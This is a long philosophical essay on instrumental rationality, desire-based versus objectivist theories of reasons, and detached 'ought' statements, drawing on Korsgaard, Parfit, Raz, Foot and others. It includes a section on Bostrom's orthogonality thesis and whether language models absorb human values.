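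A rule about desires is easy to break but unreasonable. Suppose someone wants world peace for its own sake and believes that the only way to achieve it is to kill half the world's population. It would be absurd to demand that she either start killing people or stop wanting peace. A rule about intentions, such as the one the coherence view uses to define incoherence, does seem reasonable, but Finlay thinks this is only because we can't help complying with it.

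He argues that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, and that to intend the necessary means is to intend exactly the same thing. So anyone who intends an end also intends the necessary means, at least under the description "whatever is necessary". This does not yet show that she intends the particular means she has in mind. Suppose a man wants to find a kitten in the dark so that he doesn't step on it, and believes he must turn on the light. He knows this will also startle the fish. He intends to turn on the light but not to startle the fish, even though he would do both in a single action.

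Finlay therefore has to explain why turning on the light differs from startling the fish. He compares an intention to a device that automatically follows a target. If the fish were moved to another room, the man would keep trying to turn on the light, not go looking for the fish. Since the man believes he can find the kitten only by turning on the light, his efforts to find it must be directed at turning on the light. If they are not, Finlay says, the man does not intend to find the kitten.

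Finlay gives the same diagnosis of cases that philosophers usually describe as instrumental irrationality. A smoker resolves never to smoke again but later lights a cigarette. Finlay can't imagine him doing this while still having that intention. The smoker may have given up his end, or replaced it with the end of making this cigarette his last. In Korsgaard's example, a woman wills to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when the time comes. Finlay thinks that at that moment she no longer intends to ride.

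Korsgaard explains this by saying that a person has two parts, one that wills the end and another, made up of her desires and impulses, that can resist. On this view, the woman could still will to ride while her terror carried her away. Finlay objects that she walks away voluntarily, not by reflex, so he thinks we can't treat her terror as something outside her will.

Finlay's account seems right about many smokers, but it is less convincing when the end is some way off. The man who goes to bed without intending to set the alarm he believes he needs to be at a wedding tomorrow may also have bought a present, ironed his shirt and turned down another invitation for the same morning. If he does not intend to go, it is hard to explain why he did these things. Finlay could say that he abandoned his intention at bedtime, or that he has forgotten about the alarm. But if he is thinking about the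 alarm and would leave for the wedding at once if something else woke him, it seems more natural to say that he still intends to go and is being irrational.

Finlay accepts that people can act irrationally in the ordinary sense. A footballer who loses his team the match by committing a foul in a rage is irrational in this sense, because a passing desire has overridden his stable ones. Finlay also keeps the end-relative "ought", but he thinks it has authority over a person only to the extent that she cares about the end, and that no further rule requires her to take the means.

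### Ends one does not endorse

Even if Finlay is wrong and people can break the rule, Korsgaard may be wrong that having an end involves taking it to be good. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, points out that people can be very clever in pursuing ends they think they should not pursue, as many of us are when we put off a worthwhile but difficult task. Wallace also describes a lecturer who wants to go to the beach on the first warm day of term, when he is due to teach. He may go without believing that the pleasures of the beach give him any reason to miss the class.

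A Kantian could say that the beach must at least seem good to the lecturer. Wallace agrees that desires usually make their objects seem good in some way, but he distinguishes having a thought from accepting it. The lecturer may think how pleasant the beach would be and still deny that this counts in favour of going. Korsgaard has suggested that people who act against their better judgment make an exception for the occasion. Wallace replies that if the lecturer judges that an exception is permissible, he is no longer acting against his judgment, and if he doesn't, he has chosen an end without endorsing it.

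The lecturer can also break the instrumental rule, for instance by not intending to catch the bus he believes he must take to get to the beach. Korsgaard's account does not explain what is wrong with this if he never thought the trip was worthwhile.

Wallace keeps the idea that an agent commits himself to an end, but denies that he has to endorse it. On this view, choice is a capacity distinct from both desire and judgment about what is good. Wallace therefore needs another explanation of the rule's authority, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him one based on requirements on belief. Because the lecturer intends to go to the beach, he believes that it is possible for him to get there. He also believes that this is possible only if he intends to catch the bus. If he knows that he does not intend to catch it, he should conclude that he cannot get to the beach, which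 contradicts his belief that he can.

This argument works even though he thinks the trip is a bad idea. But critics object that he may not notice that he hasn't formed the intention to catch the bus, in which case his beliefs need not conflict. Wallace could reply that it is irrational not to notice this here. Critics also doubt that intending something always involves believing it possible. For example, someone may intend to go shopping on Thursday, a holiday, without yet having a view on whether the shops will be open.

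If Wallace is right that we can commit ourselves to ends without endorsing them, Korsgaard loses one of her main reasons for saying that the instrumental rule cannot stand alone. The earlier steps of her argument may still show that having an end is more than wanting something, but they do not show that there must be ends everyone ought to have.

### One lapse, and the "shmagent"

Korsgaard also argues that a person who always gave in to timidity, idleness or depression would never really will anything. Different desires would control that person at different times, and nothing would distinguish the person's will from whichever desire was strongest. In that case, Korsgaard writes in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "I, considered as an agent, do not exist".

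This gives us at most a reason not to break the rule all the time. Finlay compares it with advice to brush one's teeth, which we can often safely ignore. If the wedding guest fails to set his alarm tonight, he will still be an agent tomorrow, so the threat to his agency does not explain what is wrong with his failure.

Korsgaard answers this better by distinguishing between attempting to will something and succeeding. She holds that taking the means is part of the standard for willing, and that an attempt can fall short of it. The wedding guest would then be willing badly tonight, even if he never ceases to be an agent. This explains what is wrong with a single lapse, but he could still ask why he has to meet the standard.

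David Enoch made this question famous in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose that an agent must aim to unify herself, or to do whatever else Korsgaard thinks is essential to agency. Someone could reply that she has no interest in being an agent and is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks this aim. She can accept Korsgaard's claims about what agency is and still ask why she should care about them, just as someone who dislikes chess can understand its rules and ask why she should try to checkmate anyone.

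Kantians usually reply that we can give up chess but not agency. If a person asks whether she has reason to be an agent and then decides on the basis of the answer, she is already acting as one. Korsgaard similarly argues that because we have to think of ourselves as free when we act, we have to regard ourselves as bound by the principles of a free will, even if we doubt that we are free.

This reply shows that the shmagent can't stand outside agency while she deliberates about whether to join it, but it doesn't clearly show that she has a reason to meet the standards of agency. Someone forced to play chess for the rest of her life might still have no reason to try to win. A Kantian could say that the chess player lacks a reason because she can ask for reasons from outside the game, whereas nobody can ask for reasons from outside agency. But this seems to establish at most that the shmagent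 must regard herself as having a reason to meet the standards of agency, which is weaker than the claim that she has one.

The reply also fits awkwardly with Korsgaard's warning that someone who never follows the instrumental rule would stop being an agent. If nobody can escape agency, it is hard to see how breaking the rule could threaten it. Korsgaard could say that agency comes in degrees, so that a person who always gives in to her impulses is still an agent, but a very poor one. We would then need to know why she should want to be a better one. Finlay notes that Buddhists and existentialists reject a unified self, and thinks that people might reasonably choose to do without one. If people ought to preserve a unified self because they want to, this supports Hume. If they ought to preserve it because another rule of reason requires it, that rule seems less obvious than the instrumental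 rule it is supposed to justify.

### The Tortoise

James Dreier tries to show, without relying on a theory of the will, that the instrumental rule has a special status. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, builds on a puzzle Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise still refuses, and he could respond in the same way to any number of extra premises. He lacks a willingness to infer one thing from others, and another premise can't supply it.

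Someone might have an end and know the necessary means, but refuse to apply the instrumental rule to any of her ends. We might try to persuade her to adopt the end of being instrumentally rational, but this would not help, because she would refuse to take the means to that end too. Dreier infers that nobody can be given reasons unless she already accepts the instrumental rule. He goes further and concludes that all reasons are ultimately instrumental.

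The first inference is more plausible than the second. Even if a person must be able to reason from ends to means before she can respond to any reasons, that requirement does not determine what her reasons are. Perhaps she has a reason to help a stranger even if helping would serve none of her ends, and needs instrumental reasoning only to work out how. The Tortoise's case doesn't support such a limit on reasons for belief either. If he looks out of the window and sees rain, he has a reason to believe that it is raining, even though he refuses to draw inferences from premises.

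Peter Railton uses the puzzle against people who ask why they should be rational at all. In his view, anyone who asks this is asking whether being rational would serve her ends, and so already relies on the instrumental rule. She also can't treat the rule as just one more end she could drop. But as Ralph Wedgwood points out, she may treat it as a capacity she has and still ask why she should exercise it.

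Korsgaard herself uses a similar regress to attack the view that the rule's authority is simply a fact about what we ought to do. Someone could accept that fact and still ask why they ought to apply it to their actions. Replying that they ought to apply it only gives them another fact of the same kind, and they can ask the same question again. A defender of such facts can answer that someone who understands that they ought to do something has already been told what to do. If they sincerely ask why they ought to do what they ought to do, they seem not to have understood the word "ought".

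### Apparent authority and malfunction

Niko Kolodny denies that the rule has any real authority, but tries to explain why it seems to. Take the runner who intends to finish a marathon but does not intend to start the training she believes is necessary. If she thinks about her situation, she will probably conclude that she has more reason either to start training or to give up the marathon. When we call her irrational, Kolodny says, we are pointing out what she already thinks she has reason to do. The rule seems binding to her because of that belief, which may be false.

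The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that Kolodny's account does not easily explain. A woman intends to kill her boss but knows that she ought to give up the plan. She believes that she has to poison the office coffee to carry it out, but she does not yet intend to poison it. If she now forms that intention, she acts against her reasons and against her own view of them. Yet she seems to satisfy some requirement, because her intentions now fit together. Kolodny can't say that she satisfies it by following her beliefs about her reasons.

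Raz thinks that breaking the rule shows only that a person's rational capacities are not working properly. He accepts that it is generally valuable for them to work properly, because this helps people do what they have reason to do, but it need not be valuable on every occasion. If a man cannot give up his intention to kill his boss, there is no value in his reasoning well about how to do it.

Raz's view also fits the nephew's case. We can say that he is reasoning badly about the poison without saying that he has any reason to reason better. The view seems less satisfactory for the runner. If a friend points out that she has made no plan to train, she will probably feel that she ought to do something about it, not merely that her friend has noticed a defect in her. Raz could reply that this pressure comes from whatever reasons she has to run the marathon, since those reasons also support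 training. If the marathon is not worth running, she may have no reason to train, however firmly she intends to run.

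## The objectivist view: some ends are bad whatever the agent wants

Objectivists hold that whether an end, such as running a marathon, is worth pursuing does not depend on who wants it. So the nephew is mistaken to want his uncle dead, even if that wish fits with everything else he wants. A Humean can agree that the wish is horrible but say that this judgment only reflects what the rest of us care about. Derek Parfit tried to answer this reply with an example in which the agent hurts only himself.

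### Pain on future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares equally about all his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone does. But if he has to choose in advance between agony next Tuesday and slight pain on Wednesday, he chooses the agony. He knows that the Tuesday pain will be far worse, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

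If only present desires count, the man has most reason to choose the agony. Parfit thinks his preference is irrational, since pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday as on any other day. The arbitrary line he draws between days seems to be part of the problem, but it can't be all of it. Hauke points out in *Against Subjectivism* that someone could avoid being arbitrary by not caring about future pain on any day, which would make him more consistent but hardly more reasonable.

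Parfit's later argument, in *On What Matters* (2011), concerns anyone who does not now care about agony they will suffer later, whatever day it falls on. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, gives it two premises: that we have reasons now to avoid future agony, and that desire-based theories, which he calls subjective accounts, cannot explain this. The conclusion is that we should reject those accounts. Sobel notes that Parfit has three arguments against them and calls only this one decisive.

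*Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer, 2020) gives a more ordinary case. A young mountaineer jumps from rock to rock above a cliff without a rope. A friend warns him that if he falls, he may spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, cursing his younger self. He answers that he couldn't care less. If he means it, and only present desires count, his future suffering gives him no reason to use a rope.

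Sobel agrees with Parfit that we all have reason to avoid future agony, but thinks a desire-based theory can explain why. As Shemmer reports Sobel's view, a person in agony by definition dislikes what he feels, and disliking something is a kind of desire, so he will have a reason to end the agony when it comes. Sobel adds that if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help herself get it later. So even Parfit's man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays has a reason on Monday to avoid it, because he will mind it the next day.

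Shemmer objects that Sobel's defence of the principle is circular. Sobel says that a person who follows it serves her own concerns, but the dispute is about whether her future concerns should count now. Being the same person throughout doesn't settle this. My birthday in ten years will be mine, and I still have no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines someone who will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money, a life that does not attract him now. It seems wrong that he must start working towards a fortune already.

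The example works well against a principle that covers every future desire, but it does much less to show that the mountaineer may ignore the wheelchair. An objectivist can easily explain why the cases differ, because agony is bad and a fortune may not be worth much. Sobel's principle makes no such distinction. Shemmer thinks future reasons only sometimes count now, depending on how far a person is justified in keeping her attitudes to the future stable. He thinks she often is justified, because people are poor judges of what they currently care about. The mountaineer may also be wrong when he says he doesn't care.

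### Street's reply

Sharon Street denies that everyone has reason to avoid future agony. Her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues that Parfit's man seems irrational mainly because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical reply, reports that she considers two ways of filling in the story.

In one version, his concerns change at midnight. On Monday he books the agonizing operation, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of the hospital. Since he can foresee this, he may also have to pay someone on Monday to lock the door. He is now like two people sharing a body, one plotting against the other. We may well object to what he does on Monday, but perhaps for the same reason we object to cruelty.

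In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, has the same attitudes all week, so he does not mind Tuesday pain even while he feels it. He stays calm during his operation, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals, and it is no longer clear that he suffers in the ordinary way. Evolution would have had to take an odd course to produce him, but if we picture him this way, it is hard to say what he is getting wrong.

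The critical reply is that Indy is not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preference may therefore respond to how pain affects him on different days, which is an ordinary thing to care about. To test this, suppose he must choose between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. One blocks his usual detachment and gives him intense suffering on a Tuesday. The other gives him moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he cared about Tuesday suffering all along, and if he picks Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

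This shows that Indy's calm made Street's case look better than it was, but not that someone who picks Tuesday is mistaken. Street can say that he is coherent and that we call him irrational because we would never choose as he does. But then she has to accept that a person can choose torment over a milder pain, knowing exactly what both will be like, without making a mistake.

Parfit has to accept that this person has a reason he might never discover, however well he reasoned from what he now cares about. Parfit must also explain how we know that our own concern for every day of the week is correct, since the Tuesday man may be just as sure that his is correct. The natural answer is that anyone who knows what agony is like can see why it is bad on any day, but the Tuesday man may also know what it is like, from previous Tuesdays.

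Most people would probably find Street's conclusion harder to accept, at least about agony. But the agony argument concerns only the agent's own pain. The nephew might agree that he has reason to avoid a painful death himself and still ask what that has to do with his uncle. An objectivist needs a further premise to answer him, such as that pain matters whoever feels it.

### How a good end gives reasons for the means

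If the uncle's death is a bad end, it is hard to believe that the poisoner has any reason to use a larger dose. Yet the chemist seems right to say that the poisoner should use one. A value-based theory can account for both judgments.

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit says that the facts that make an aim worth achieving give us a reason to have it and to try to achieve it. The desire is no part of this reason, which we would still have if we lost the desire. His theory and desire-based theories usually have the same implications about whether someone has a reason, because most of what people want is in some way worth achieving. They are more likely to differ about how strong the reason is. On most desire-based theories, its strength depends on how much the person wants the thing, rather than on how good the thing would be, as Parfit holds.

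Parfit allows desires an indirect role. Fulfilling a desire may be pleasant, and living with it unfulfilled may be distressing or distracting. These facts can be reasons, although the desire itself is not. This is slightly awkward in the nephew's case, because his uncle's death would please him enormously. An objectivist could say that this pleasure gives him a reason to kill, but that the value of his uncle's life vastly outweighs that reason. Schroeder, as a Humean, can say something similar. Or the objectivist could deny that pleasure in a killing is worth anything, which sounds better but means that not every pleasure gives a reason.

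On the approach that *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) calls familiar and promising, the considerations in favour of an end also count in favour of the means to it. Adopting the end doesn't add to these considerations, so the bootstrapping problem does not arise. Raz denies that a would-be murderer gets a reason to poison someone by making the death his goal. The chemist may be right about what it would take to kill the uncle, but a worthless end provides no reason to take those steps.

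It also follows that people can have reason to take the means to ends they do not have. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old child. Feeding the child is not one of her ends, though she will do it to stop the crying or to avoid prosecution. She plainly has a reason to feed him. Raz thinks it would make no sense to accept this but deny that she has a reason to buy food.

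Raz holds that when a person has an undefeated reason to do something, she has reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the available plans that would make it possible. Someone with such a reason to be in Oxford has reason to drive there or take the train, but not to do both. The reason must be undefeated. Suppose a woman can see only one of three good films tonight, and films A and B are equally good choices and both better than film C. She has reason to buy a ticket for A or B, but not for C, even though C is a good film.

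### The don and the professor

Philosophers disagree about how much the reasons for an end also support the means to it. In one case, a college's policy can improve only if someone kills an old don, so a good end requires a monstrous means. In another, Professor Procrastinate ought to write a book review. Accepting the commission is a harmless means, but he probably won't write the review even if he accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these cases to test several principles, including three about necessary means.

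| Principle | Killing the don | Accepting the commission |
|---|---|---|
| If you ought to pursue the end, you ought to take the means | No problem, if the college ought not to reform | Counts against the principle |
| If you have a reason to pursue the end, you have an equally strong reason to take the means | Counts against the principle | Counts against the principle |
| If you have a reason to pursue the end, you have some reason to take the means | Counts against the principle | No problem, if he might still write the review |

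The college example doesn't refute the principle about "ought", because the need for a murder is itself a strong reason against reform. But the college still seems to have some reason to improve its policy, so each of the principles about reasons implies that there is a reason to kill the don. One could again reply that this reason is too weak to mention. Raz's condition, which requires an undefeated reason, suggests instead that the reason for reform doesn't support the killing if the need for a murder defeats it. This seems right, but it means that we can't always settle whether to pursue an end before looking at the means.

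Professor Dispatch is in the same position as Professor Procrastinate, but is very likely to write the review if he accepts. The review would be equally valuable from either man, and neither can write it without accepting, yet Procrastinate seems to have less reason to accept. So the strength of a reason for the means depends partly on how likely the means is to lead to the end, even when the end is impossible without it. Raz adds that if someone is certain not to do a thing, she has no reason to take steps towards it. If he is right, a professor who would certainly never write the review has no reason to accept. The principle about "ought" may still hold, if Kiesewetter is right that Procrastinate ought to accept the commission and then write the review.

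Means that are sufficient but not necessary raise different problems. If a man ought to take a job in Alaska, flying would be a sufficient means of getting there. But he ought not to fly if the fare is more than he would earn and a merchant ship will take him for free.

Ryan Millsap has shown that we get absurd results if every reason for an end gives some reason for each necessary means and some reason for each sufficient means. Suppose you have a reason to visit a sick friend. You can't visit her without either visiting her or robbing a bank, so doing at least one of the two is a necessary means, and you have a reason to do it. Robbing a bank is a sufficient means to doing at least one of the two, so you have a reason to rob a bank. By the same argument, you have a reason to do anything else. One repair is to let only reasons for final ends give reasons for means, so that we can't apply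 the principles again to their own results.

A Humean also needs such principles to get from what a person wants to what she has reason to do about it, so the cases of the don and the professor are not objections to objectivism in particular. They do show that "the end is good, so there is reason to take the means" is too simple.

### Foot's natural goodness

Parfit thinks nobody can explain the concept of a reason in other terms, so he does not try to derive reasons from more familiar facts. Foot did try, after giving up her view that morality binds only people who care about it. She argued in *Natural Goodness* that we can judge human ends the way we judge the roots of an oak.

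An oak needs sturdy roots, so an oak with feeble roots is defective, even if we would like it to fall down. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is also defective. These judgments depend on how that kind of living thing lives, not on what any member of the kind wants. Foot thinks we judge a person's will in the same way. Human beings can't live well unless they can rely on each other's promises, so someone who breaks his word whenever it pays is defective as a human being. His reasoning is defective too, because acting well for reasons is part of how humans live. On this view, the nephew's hatred doesn't excuse him.

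The main objection is that what is natural for a species need not be good. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which helps them to breed. Human beings have probably always been capable of great cruelty to outsiders, and sometimes they have benefited from it. If the standard is what helps members of a kind to survive and reproduce, some ends that Foot would condemn may count as good. She replies that human good is much wider than survival and reproduction, so someone who chooses not to have children need not be defective. But then we have to decide which ways of living are good for us, and facts about the species probably can't settle this without some prior view about what is worth having.

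John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It might agree that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why it should hunt with the others. Foot would say that a human being who asks why she should be just has failed to see a reason that exists. That may be true, but the comparison with wolves will not do much to persuade someone who already doubts that the reason exists.

Foot's theory also implies that a human who, like Indy, didn't look ahead to next Tuesday's pain would be defective, because looking ahead to pain is part of how humans avoid injury. But if a whole species were like Indy and lived perfectly well, there might be nothing wrong with its members, and Foot could agree with Street about them.

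### The orthogonality thesis

Foot's theory may not apply to machines, since they are not living things, but Parfit's does not depend on what kind of thing the agent is. If filling the universe with paperclips is not worthwhile, a paperclip maximizer has a bad end, and one might hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice this and stop.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues against relying on this hope. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom admits that a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

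Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can be true even if some goals are objectively better than others, because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He illustrates this with Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man could be superb at arranging his week so that all his pain falls on that day, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense even if Parfit is right that he is irrational.

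Bostrom goes further and supposes that there are moral facts which motivate anyone who fully understands them. A machine might still plan perfectly but lack the ability to understand those facts. Or its beliefs about them might motivate it, but less strongly than some other desire. It might even be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire. Any one of these possibilities is enough for the thesis, which is only about which minds could exist. Bostrom adds in a footnote that this does not mean it would be easy to give a machine an arbitrary goal.

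### Would a better reasoner have better ends?

Some objectivists reply that a machine able to outwit humanity would have to be good at discovering truths of all sorts, including mathematical ones that no experiment reveals. If there are also truths about which ends are worth pursuing, it would be odd for the machine to miss only those. Humans seem to offer a precedent. Evolution shaped us to survive and have children, yet people have thought about the inclinations it gave them and come to reject some. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer doesn't make one likely, since we can also imagine a brilliant biologist who thinks evolution is a myth.

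For this to work, the machine would have to discover that its end was bad, and the discovery would have to change what it did, but neither is certain. We can often detect a false assumption in mathematics because it leads to a contradiction, but a bad end need not lead to one. Parfit's man is a problem for the Humean because he never contradicts himself. If reasoning mostly makes our attitudes more coherent, a machine that starts out caring about paperclips may end up caring about them more coherently. An objectivist can reply that we also learn new truths directly through reflection. But able philosophers have reflected on these questions all their lives and still disagree, so intelligence alone doesn't seem to be enough.

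Even a machine that made the discovery might not act on it. People often admit that an end is not worth pursuing and pursue it anyway, as Wallace's lecturer does when he goes to the beach. The reply is best understood as a claim about what very capable machines would probably be like. It gives some hope to people who already believe in objective values, but it does not affect Bostrom's claim about possible minds. If we defined "intelligence" to include knowing which ends are good, the thesis would be false, but a machine that planned brilliantly without this knowledge would be just as dangerous.

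Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies, without appealing to objective values, that the thesis applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He argues that because these programs learn statistical patterns from text that people have written, they absorb human values together with human knowledge. He also thinks that an intelligence without such values could not cope with the real world, because of the frame problem. Any real decision involves so many interacting facts and possible consequences that no physical computer could check them all. Values make the search manageable by picking out what is relevant. On this view, a machine that tried to calculate the best way to serve one fixed goal would never finish.

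The frame problem may show that an intelligent system needs some values to guide its attention, but not that those values must be good. An experienced poisoner immediately focuses on the dose and the alibi and ignores the wallpaper. A machine also doesn't need exact calculations to pursue a bad end. People get rich using rough guesses, and a machine could presumably make paperclips the same way.

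Heylighen's point about human text is harder to dismiss, since it concerns how engineers build these systems. But people have written down cruel values as well as kind ones, and a program that can describe human values need not be guided by them. Heylighen also holds that language models have no drives of their own, such as self-preservation, and take their goals from what users ask for. If so, a user with a bad end can supply one. Heylighen accepts that more work is needed to make sure the models apply the ethical values they have learned. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the thesis does not apply to them, because a program that fails to apply the good values it has learned may be just as capable in other respects.

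## Judging a plan by aims one does not share

Someone who thinks an end is bad, or who simply hopes that another person fails, can still say what that person should do to succeed. In *The Gap Between "Is" and "Should"* (1964), Max Black used a harmless example about two chess champions, Bobby Fischer and Mikhail Botvinnik:

1. Fischer wants to mate Botvinnik.
2. He can do it only by moving his queen.
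3. Therefore, Fischer should move his queen.

Black meant this as a counterexample to the doctrine, usually credited to Hume, that no "ought" follows from an "is". The first two lines state facts, and Black thought that they entail the third. *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis* replies that Black misstated the doctrine, which it takes to be that no ethical statement follows from statements of fact. Black took it to be that only statements of fact follow from statements of fact. A remark about a queen is hardly an ethical statement, so Black's argument could be valid without refuting the thesis about ethics.

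The argument is probably not valid as it stands. Suppose blackmailers have threatened to hurt Fischer's sister unless he loses. He still wants to mate Botvinnik, and moving the queen is still the only way to do it, but few people would conclude that he should move the queen. Black did say that the game is under way and Fischer is playing it to win, so the first line does not describe an idle wish. But it could still describe a strong wish that something else outweighs. We could repair the argument by reading the conclusion as "To mate Botvinnik, Fischer should move his queen". The conclusion then follows from the second line alone, and the first line only explains why anyone would be interested in that end.

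A spectator who supports Botvinnik might notice the move and whisper to his neighbour, "Fischer should move his queen, but I hope he misses it." He would not be contradicting himself. His remark commits him to a claim about the board, which he would have to take back if his neighbour pointed out that Botvinnik could block the check with a bishop. It does not commit him to wanting Fischer to win, to thinking that it would be good if he did, or even to a view on whether wanting to win gives Fischer a reason to move the queen.

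### Detached statements

Raz called remarks like the spectator's "detached statements". *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) discusses several of his examples. In one, a man at a dinner party tells a vegetarian friend that he should not eat a certain dish because it contains meat. The speaker eats meat himself and doesn't think his friend has any reason to avoid the dish. He is saying what his friend should do from a vegetarian's point of view, and his friend understands this. If a fellow vegetarian used the same words to say what she herself thinks he should do, her statement would be committed.

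In another example, an Orthodox Jew who doesn't know much about Rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in it, what he should do. The Catholic can answer without accepting the law. Lawyers talk this way all the time. A lawyer can tell a client that he ought to pay £80 in income tax without judging whether the tax is fair. *Legal Statements* similarly points out that someone who says "You cannot park here" may only be describing the law, not trying to guide the driver.

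It is harder to say exactly what the man at the dinner party is asserting. One answer is that if his friend intends to follow vegetarian principles, the friend ought not to eat the dish. McBride rejects this because it would let the friend create an "ought" just by forming an intention, which is the bootstrapping problem again. He instead proposes a wide-scope version, in which the friend ought to make it the case that if he intends to follow vegetarian principles, he doesn't eat the dish. The friend can comply by leaving the dish alone or by giving up vegetarianism.

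McBride tests this proposal on a more disturbing case. It implies that a person ought to make it the case that, if he intends to be a serial killer, he murders several people. He can comply by dropping the intention, and the norm against murder means he should comply that way. If he is a psychopath who can't drop it, McBride says he ought to break the requirement by killing nobody.

The proposal avoids bootstrapping, but it doesn't fit the lawyer's remark very well. If the client is a tax evader with no intention of obeying the law, then on McBride's analysis he already meets the requirement, because he lacks the intention it mentions. Yet the lawyer surely means that the client is failing to do what he legally ought to do. Likewise, if Fischer lost interest in winning and moved a pawn, he would still not be doing what the spectator said he should do. It seems simpler to say that the lawyer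 and the spectator each measure an action against a standard and leave open whether anyone has to meet it.

### Inverted commas and good burglars

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare described a different way of using value words without endorsing anything. He observed that people sometimes use them as if in inverted commas, to refer to other people's valuations. For example, a teenager who says that his aunt knows all the "best" families may mean only that she knows the families she calls the best.

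The spectator is not reporting the opinion of Fischer or his supporters. He may be the only person in the hall who has noticed the queen move, and if they all think Fischer should move a rook, they are wrong about how to mate Botvinnik. Similarly, the vegetarian's friend at the dinner party can't be reporting the vegetarian's opinion of the dish, because the vegetarian has none until his friend tells him what is in it. An inverted-commas remark is true only if certain people hold a certain opinion, whereas someone who makes a detached judgement applies their standard and may find that their opinion is mistaken.

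Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) helps explain how the standard can come from the words alone. We can split "red car" into "red" and "car", but we can't split "good burglar" in the same way, because we need the noun to know what the person is supposed to be good at. A magistrate who calls a defendant a good burglar means that he is skilled at getting into houses and leaving with the valuables. She can say this without approving of burglary, and she can consistently sentence him for it.

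The word "burglar" implies a usual standard for judging burglars, but a particular burglar may have a different aim, and we have to know that aim to judge his plan. Suppose a homeless man breaks into a jeweller's shop because he wants to spend the winter in prison. A good burglar would cut the alarm, but this man should leave it on so that he gets caught.

### Aims, information and options

A remark about what someone should do can also leave unstated whose information it is based on. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) imagines that a friend who knows little about finance asks him for advice. She wants only to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and she believes Megamotors shares are a good investment. Hubin knows the shares are about to crash.

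If we go by the friend's own desires and beliefs, which Hubin calls a fully subjective evaluation, it is rational for her to buy the shares. But he thinks it would be perverse to tell her she ought to buy them. She wants to know how to make money, not how to do what she believes will make money. Hubin would therefore combine her desires with corrected beliefs, in what he calls a hybrid evaluation, and tell her to put her money elsewhere. He considers this the typical kind of rational advice.

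The fully subjective evaluation is more useful for judging the investor herself. If she had bought the shares without talking to anyone, the purchase would have been a mistake, but not a stupid one. We can still use it to criticize people whose beliefs are fine. Hubin mentions a gambler whose bets are a mistake given his own aims and beliefs. He cares only about his winnings and knows that the events he is betting on don't affect one another, but he bets as though they did.

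Sometimes the two evaluations differ even more. A mathematician may want to prove a conjecture that, unknown to anyone, cannot be proved. It can be rational for her to try on the fully subjective evaluation, but nothing she does counts as a means to her end on the hybrid one.

Correcting a person's beliefs need not mean giving her every relevant fact, because an adviser can correct them only with what he knows. A chess commentator with a computer may say that Fischer should have moved his queen, even if no human player could have seen why. That is a fair judgment of the move, but it would be unfair to fault Fischer for missing it.

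We also have to decide which options to consider. Adding numbers to Hubin's example shows how these decisions affect the verdict. The investor has $10,000 and plans to put all of it into Megamotors for a year. She thinks the shares have a 0.8 chance of being worth $15,000 by then and a 0.2 chance of being worth $5,000. She could instead buy a fund that is equally likely to leave her with $12,000 or $10,000, or open a savings account that will certainly leave her with $10,300. Her adviser agrees about the fund and the account but knows that the shares will be worth only $2,000.

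By her own beliefs, the shares will leave her with an average of $13,000 (0.8 × $15,000 + 0.2 × $5,000), which is better than the fund's average of $11,000. By his beliefs, the fund is the best of the three.

Her adviser may then think of an option she has not considered, which is to bet against Megamotors. She would borrow $10,000 worth of the shares, sell them at once, and buy them back for $2,000 after the crash. Ignoring costs, she would end the year with $18,000. But if her own beliefs were right, this would be the worst choice, leaving her with only $7,000 on average.

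| What she wants | Whose beliefs | Options | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible, on average | Hers | Shares, fund, account | Buy the shares |
| As much money as possible, on average | Her adviser's | Shares, fund, account | Buy the fund |
| As much money as possible, on average | Her adviser's | Shares, fund, account, betting against the shares | Bet against the shares |
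| As much money as possible, on average | Her adviser's | Shares, account | Open the account |
| At least $10,200, to pay for a course | Hers | Shares, fund, account | Open the account |

The last row shows that her plan can be wrong even by her own beliefs, because the savings account is certain to give her enough for the course and the shares are not. The plan may also conflict with her other aims. If her adviser learned about the crash because he works for Megamotors, betting against the shares might be a crime, and she presumably wants to stay out of prison.

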